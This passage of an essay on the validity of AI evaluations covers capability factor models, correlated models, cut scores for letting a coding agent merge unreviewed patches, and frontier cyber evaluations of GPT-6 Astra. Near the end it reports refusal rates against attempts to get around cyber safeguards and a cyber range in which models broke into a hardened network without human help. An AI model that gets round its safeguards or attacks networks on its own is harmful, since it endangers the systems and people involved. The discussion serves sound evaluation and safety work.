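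The proposal's main advantage over a claim like "Our benchmark measures reasoning" is that it makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong, such as a correlation of zero between reasoning and emotional intelligence. On current evidence, that prediction would probably be wrong, because nearly all benchmarks correlate. But a correlation wouldn't necessarily mean that the two abilities are related in language models. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so size alone could make both scores rise together.

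### Kearns's structured capabilities model

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns tries to separate the effects of model size, measurement error and capability on benchmark scores. He compares his method with two existing ones that each leave something out.

Factor models, which come from psychology, allow for error in each test but ignore model size, because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. The main "ability" they find in language models may therefore mostly reflect model size. Observational scaling laws, which come from computer science, reduce a model's benchmark scores to a few numbers, treat these as its capabilities, and use them to predict other scores. They don't allow for measurement error, so if a model loses points because of an oddly worded instruction, the method counts the loss as a lack of capability.

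The structured capabilities model puts size first, capability in the middle and error at the end:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × capability + error

Here w is how much a capability grows with size, and the loading is how strongly a test depends on that capability. The model has five capabilities, and a test can depend on several at once. Kearns first transforms the scores to allow for lucky guesses and because scores usually rise with size in an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line.

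Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. Size therefore explains some of the overlap between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

In the comparison with factor models, adding size improved two standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity. But the versions without size did slightly better on measures of fit alone.

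Kearns also argues that the general factor other researchers have found is an illusion created by size. An ordinary factor model gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tasks share. In his model, which includes size and transforms the scores, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. When he left size out but kept the transformation, the shares were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The transformation, not the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Any count of capabilities should be treated with caution, since a technical choice about the shape of a curve can change the count from one to three. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) similarly notes that the number of additional factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data.

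To compare his model with scaling laws, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and predicted the scores on the missing task. He used the lowest 80 percent of scores on that task to fit the prediction and the top 20 percent to test it.

| Method | Average squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
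| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |

His model was more accurate than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70 percent of its average advantage comes from a single task, on temporal sequences, where both methods did badly. The results reasonably support including size in such models, but they don't show that this one predicts better. All the tasks were multiple-choice, and the models tested are old. Outsiders can't use the method on many commercial models because the developers don't publish their size.

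### Models are not a random sample

A more basic objection to all these correlations is that language models are fewer and less independent than the people psychologists test, who number in the thousands and grew up separately. Many models are variants of one another, and most learned from much the same web text. The 4,576 models on the leaderboard that Kearns used had only 64 architectures. Earlier researchers who tried to remove redundant models from a previous version of that leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591.

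When models from the same developer are near copies of each other, a correlation across models is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.5 between two benchmarks across 80 models. If the models were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.32 to 0.65. But if they come from ten developers and each developer's eight models are near copies, the study has in effect only ten cases. The interval then runs from about −0.19 to 0.86, which includes zero, so the two abilities might not be related at all.

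Shared training can also make scores correlate without a common ability. If some developers buy a large collection of mathematics and law textbooks and others don't, mathematics and law scores will rise together across models, even if learning one subject does nothing for the other. Models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they have the same developer or architecture. More accurate models agree more in their errors. A sound item can therefore appear to have the wrong answer key because the strongest models all learned the same misconception.

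Researchers can partly answer this objection by checking whether a result depends on one family of models. The study of item-level data repeated its MMLU-Pro analysis on 122 models, leaving out one developer's models at a time, and the estimates of difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable. This suggests that no single developer has much influence on the estimates, but it can't rule out an effect of the web text that all the developers used.

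Experiments are better than leaderboard correlations for testing whether two capabilities are separate, and AI researchers can run experiments that psychologists can't. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests intervening on the causes of a capability, such as the training data. For example, a developer could train one copy of a model on extra mathematics and not another. If the first copy improves on unfamiliar mathematics tests but not on trivia, that is some evidence that mathematical ability is a separate capability. *BenchScope* (2026) cites work of this kind in which training on long chains of reasoning improved formal reasoning but made models worse at following instructions. Correlations across a leaderboard might have suggested that these two abilities always go together. Clean experiments are rare, though, because extra training usually changes several things at once.

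Correlations can't show whether scores come from two related abilities or from one general ability with two specialized ones beneath it. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, both can produce exactly the same scores. Testing more models of the same sort would not help to choose between these explanations.

An evaluator who claims that a model has a trait should present correlations as evidence about models built in roughly the same way, and look for experimental evidence before extending the claim to a new kind of system. A correlation that comes from shared training may predict well for the next model trained on similar data, but it could fail without warning when a developer changes how models are trained.

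This problem mostly does not affect a domain target. The firm's estimate is based on a random sample of its own bugs, so it would be just as good if no other agent existed. The firm still needs error analysis to make sure that each score is right.

### Publishing results item by item

Outsiders can make few of these checks if a developer publishes only a total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should normally publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Evaluators produce all of this anyway, but most of it is lost once they calculate the average. As a demonstration, the researchers built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, in a common format. With this data, a small team can look for wrong answer keys or compare benchmarks without paying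 to run hundreds of models.

One drawback of publishing items is that they end up in training data. The paper replies that developers can filter out items they know about, and that outsiders can use the published responses to investigate suspected contamination. Filtering works only if developers do it, which is also the weakness of canary strings. Publishing responses makes contamination worse, because a strong model's correct answers work as an answer key. The paper's other suggestions are more convincing: holding back some items, giving the data only to verified researchers, or publishing after a fixed delay.

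Evaluators could also publish each item's scores under a code number and keep its text private. Other researchers could then calculate discrimination and find suspicious items, but they would have to ask the evaluator to read them. For tests of hazardous abilities, whose items may be dangerous, this is probably as much as anyone should publish.

The firm should keep the full table of reports, patches, test results and developers' verdicts, even though it has no reason to publish its bugs. If the supplier replaces the model and the score drops by five points, the engineers can see which bugs the new version failed to fix and read those transcripts first.

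## From a score to a deployment decision

The firm's manager still has to decide whether the agent may merge patches that nobody has read. The agent can hand back a bug when it is unsure. Suppose the firm drew old bugs at random until the agent had submitted 100 patches, and developers judged three of them bad. The test used old bugs on test computers, but the decision is about next year's bugs in a product that customers use.

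### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, asks testers to write down every step between a test taker's responses and the final decision, with the assumptions behind each step. They then look for evidence for and against those assumptions. Testing specialists call this approach argument-based validity. The firm's argument has four steps:

| Step | What the firm concludes | Evidence it needs |
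|---|---|---|
| From response to score | This patch is good, or it is bad | Developers' verdicts on the patches, including those that passed the tests |
| From score to task domain | About the same share of patches for all such bugs would be bad | A random draw from the records, enough items, no contamination |
| From task domain to conditions of use | The share will stay about the same on live bugs next year | The same model, prompt and limits; a comparison of new bug reports with old ones; a trial on live bugs |
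| From expected performance to decision | Merging without review is better than reviewing | The costs of reviews and bad merges, who bears them, and side effects |

More evidence for one step of the argument doesn't strengthen a different, weak step. Adding another hundred old bugs to the test would make the second conclusion more precise, but it wouldn't support the third if customers have started to report different faults. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) use Kane's comparison of such an argument to a bridge, which can collapse if a single span fails. They advise researchers to focus on the weakest points.

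Sometimes the evidence supports a weaker claim than the evaluator wanted to make. Freiesleben and Zezulka's example is ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs that researchers used to track progress in image recognition. When another team rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore decent evidence of which model is better, but poor evidence of how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. A buyer choosing between two models may need only the ranking. The firm needs to know how often the agent is wrong, because even the best agent on the market may make too many bad patches.

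Freiesleben and Zezulka write the decision rule as d(s), which assigns an action to each score s. Following Kane, they require that the rule reflect the costs and benefits of each action, treat the affected groups fairly, and cause no harm to the wider system that another rule would avoid. Even a perfectly accurate score would not reveal two problems that could arise at the firm. Customers writing in a second language might send more incomplete reports, and if the agent makes more bad patches from those reports, these customers will suffer more than their share of the faults. In the wider system, developers who no longer read patches may become less familiar with the code and then take longer to undo a bad merge.

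### When sound studies do not connect

A conclusion may not follow even if good evidence supports every step of the argument for it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines arguments that combine separate studies. In one hypothetical example, a model answers 90 percent of a benchmark's legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in an application's drafts. Together, these results don't show that the application's memos are reliable once a lawyer has checked them, because the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can find the right cases and the lawyers looked only for invented citations. If the application leaves out an essential case on 20 percent of requests, one memo in five is defective, even though both studies are correct.

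To find such gaps, Reynolds compares what one study measured with what the next assumes on five points: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A supplier's benchmark score and the firm's decision probably differ on all five. The supplier tested an earlier version of the model with its own scaffold, on public bugs, and counted passed tests instead of bad merges.

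Two studies can match under every heading and still mislead when someone combines them. Suppose two systems each draft 1,000 memos. The weaker system produces 180 defective drafts, mostly with invented citations, and lawyers catch 175. The stronger one produces 20, mostly by leaving out an important case, and lawyers catch five. Overall, the lawyers catch 180 of 200 defective drafts, or 90 percent. Anyone who applies that rate to the stronger system will expect two defective memos to remain after review, but 15 will, three times as many as the weaker system leaves. Reynolds describes this type of failure without the numbers. Finding it requires knowing how each system goes wrong, which comparing headings doesn't reveal.

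Reynolds acknowledges that Kane's approach already allows for these checks, and presents the five headings as a way to make them routine. The practical advice is often to skip the long chain of inferences and test the application directly. If a law firm tests the whole application, including the lawyers' review, on its own requests, it doesn't need to show that a benchmark score predicts the result. The firm with the coding agent can likewise use a test on its own bugs in place of the supplier's score.

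### Cut scores in education

A cut score is the score at which a decision changes, such as the pass mark of a nursing exam. Schools and licensing boards often set it with the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. Each expert on a panel imagines a candidate who is only just qualified and estimates the chance that this candidate would get each item right. If an expert's estimates for three items are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, that expert's cut score is their sum, 2.0 out of 3. The panel then averages the experts' cut scores, often after a discussion in which the experts see how real candidates did.

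The Angoff method relies on the experts' experience of people. A senior nurse has worked with many beginners and can picture one who is barely safe to practice. Nobody has comparable experience of a barely acceptable coding agent, and a developer's sense of which bugs are hard may be a poor guide to which ones an agent gets wrong. A nurse who passes also starts work under supervision, whereas the firm is considering whether to remove supervision from the agent. The firm can still follow Angoff panels in asking several people for independent judgments and setting the passing score before anyone sees the agent's result.

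### Deriving the cut from losses

The firm can calculate its cut score from what each kind of mistake costs. Undoing a bad merge takes eight hours, which comes to $1,000 if a developer's time costs $125 an hour. Reviewing a patch takes 24 minutes, or $50. Let p be the share of the agent's patches that are bad, and assume that a reviewer catches every one. The expected cost per patch is then

with review: $50

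without review: p × $1,000

The two costs are equal when p = 50 / 1,000 = 0.05, so merging without review is cheaper only if fewer than 5 percent of patches are bad. Bugs that the agent hands back cost the same either way, so they don't affect the comparison.

Three bad patches out of 100 is below 5 percent, but the agent may have been lucky. To have 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, the firm needs a result that an agent with a rate of exactly 5 percent would achieve at most one time in 20. The chance that such an agent makes no more than one bad patch in 100 is

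0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.006 + 0.031 = 0.037

At the break-even rate, the chance of no more than two bad patches is about 0.118, and the chance of no more than three is about 0.26. The firm can therefore accept at most one bad patch in 100. It found three, which is too many because an agent at the break-even rate would do that well about a quarter of the time.

A small test with this rule also turns away many good agents. An agent that makes bad patches only 2 percent of the time would save the firm $30 per patch, but it would usually fail a test of 100:

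| Patches tested | Most bad patches allowed | Chance that an agent with a 2 percent rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 100 | 1 | 40% |
| 200 | 4 | 63% |
| 500 | 16 | 97% |

The firm has reason to keep reviewing for now, even though the best estimate is 3 percent and at that rate it wastes $20 on every patch it reviews. That loss would justify stopping if the firm had to decide once and for all, but each patch it reviews provides new evidence on live bugs. Once review stops, the firm hears of bad patches mainly from customers. If 3 percent is the true rate, reviewing another 500 patches costs $10,000 more than merging them unread, and the firm can then apply the last row of the table to those 500. It should fix that number in advance, because a manager who checks the count every week and stops at the first favorable result gives the agent many chances to pass by luck.

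Reynolds likewise uses three verdicts instead of pass and fail. In a hypothetical example, a law firm will let an application draft memos for lawyers to review if fewer than 3 percent of the reviewed memos are defective and none contains a citation that can't be traced to a source.

| Type of request | Defective memos after review | 95 percent bound on the true rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a termination clause enforceable? | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
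| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| How much notice is reasonable? | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |

"Unresolved" means that more cases might settle the question, and the coding firm's result is also unresolved. The law firm may authorize the supported use and leave out the defeated one, because it registered the types of request separately before the test. Dividing the results after the test is much less safe. If each of the agent's patches has a 10 percent chance of being bad, whatever the type of bug, a group of 12 still has a 28 percent chance of containing no bad ones, so a manager who looks through several small groups will probably find one that seems perfect.

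### What the calculation assumes

The 5 percent figure assumes that reviewers catch every bad patch. If they catch only 80 percent, review is worth less, and the break-even rate rises to 50 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 6.25 percent.

It also assumes that $1,000 is the average loss, and a rare disaster can change that average a lot. If one bad merge in 50 deletes customer data and costs $100,000, the average loss is $2,980 and the break-even rate falls to 1.7 percent. A test of 100 patches would then be too small, because even a perfect result leaves rates of up to about 3 percent plausible. The firm would need about 180 patches without a bad one. It also couldn't learn how often disasters happen from a test of this size. The firm does better to keep the agent away from code where disasters can happen, as its target already excludes login and payments.

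The confidence calculation assumes that the patches are independent draws from the work the agent will do. If many of the bugs come from one faulty component, 100 patches provide less evidence than 100 independent ones would. The calculation also assumes that every verdict is correct. Because only one bad patch is allowed, mistaking a single bad patch for a good one can reverse the decision, so two developers should read each patch. The 95 percent level is a choice, and a firm that could undo bad merges in minutes might reasonably accept lower confidence.

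### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

The firm wants to show that failures are rare. Evaluators of hazardous abilities want to know whether a model can do something at all, and showing that it can takes much less evidence than showing that it can't. One genuine success can be enough, whereas a failed test gives only a lower bound on what the model might do with better elicitation. To rule a capability out, evaluators have to try hard to elicit it and test every route to the harm that they can think of.

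Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar problem in sociology. In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out, using years of survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. Such failures would show that grades are unpredictable only if the teams had used varied enough methods and enough data, and the survey had recorded everything important. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the families found that it hadn't. One girl got better grades than predicted thanks to strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey didn't cover. The failures still support the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data usually available will be poor. Likewise, a model's failures support the claim that it can't do something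 with the methods tried.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on the FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top class, Elite. Failing every Elite challenge doesn't rule out very dangerous skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the same model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and developed working attacks from them.

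The evidence needed to show that a model has a capability depends on how the claim is worded. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. One requires it to produce working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human help. A single success can't establish a claim about many systems, so evaluators need wide coverage to rule this capability in as well as out. A few convincing demonstrations could establish the other criterion, which is that the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

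### Capability thresholds and safeguards

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that tie capability thresholds to safeguards. OpenAI's framework sets two levels, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to release it.

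OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset result that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as attacks by human experts. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership based on "holistic judgment", not test scores alone. Judgment is useful because scores can mislead. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test based on known flaws, but OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. However, a judgment is harder for outsiders to check than a cut score published in advance.

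In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and monitored all uses of the model as an agent. OpenAI was right to require evidence that these safeguards were unnecessary before going without them. The firm likewise keeps reviewing patches until it has good evidence that bad ones are rare, because wrongly dropping a safeguard does more harm than keeping it a while longer.

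On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced. Under the framework, a threshold determines which safeguards a model needs, and the company may release even a Critical model if it judges those safeguards sufficient. The release therefore also depended on the claim that the safeguards work, which is another claim that something won't happen. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI adds other layers, including automatic filters and limits on who gets the most advanced features, so the refusal rate alone doesn't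 show how safe the release was. The case for release needs evidence about how all the layers work together against attackers who keep trying.

A developer can also change its thresholds. The 2025 framework said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on August 18, after the warning about Astra. There may be good reasons to revise rules written before such a model existed. But a cut score protects against wishful thinking mainly because people set it before they know the result, and revising it while a model is waiting for release weakens that protection.

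The EU's Code of Practice addresses the evidence more directly, committing the developers who sign it to evaluations with internal and external validity. A result is internally valid if it is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method, and externally valid if it also holds outside the test. In Kane's chain, internal validity covers the score, and external validity covers most of the steps from the score to the conditions of use. A developer would need both before telling a regulator that a model can't evade human oversight, and benchmarks with no questions about this provide neither.

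### The Zero Energy test

A recent British test shows how far a strong result can support such an argument. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The target was the ability to compromise a well-defended company network without human help. The designers had planted a weakness in earlier ranges but not in this one, so a model had to find its own way in.

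| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the title refers to the fastest single run. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of AISI's older and weaker ranges, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

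The test conditions limit what can be concluded from the result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automatic defenses but no security team monitoring it and responding. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, as if they were attackers who already had a foothold, although the models had no passwords. The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search through.

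Twelve successes in 12 runs leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this. With 95 percent confidence, its success rate on this network under these conditions is at least 78 percent. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they count as one item tried 12 times. They provide very little evidence about the share of real companies the model could break into, and none about whether it could avoid detection by a security team. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are even weaker evidence, and the institute acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

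The institute believes the results support OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models, particularly on the criterion about new attacks on hardened targets. This is reasonable because the network was hardened, the models had only a general goal, and they did original security research that the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The setup error matters most for the criterion's words "from start to finish". The models didn't have to get their first foothold from outside, so this test alone doesn't prove that part of the criterion. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical on other evidence, so the rating doesn't depend on this test.

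Switching off the safeguards was right for a capability rating, but a decision about public release depends most on how the model performs with them on, and the institute states that its results don't reflect that. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the tested version had, so the test doesn't measure how well those work. The next version of the range will at least address the setup error by separately testing a model that starts outside the network and one that already has a foothold.
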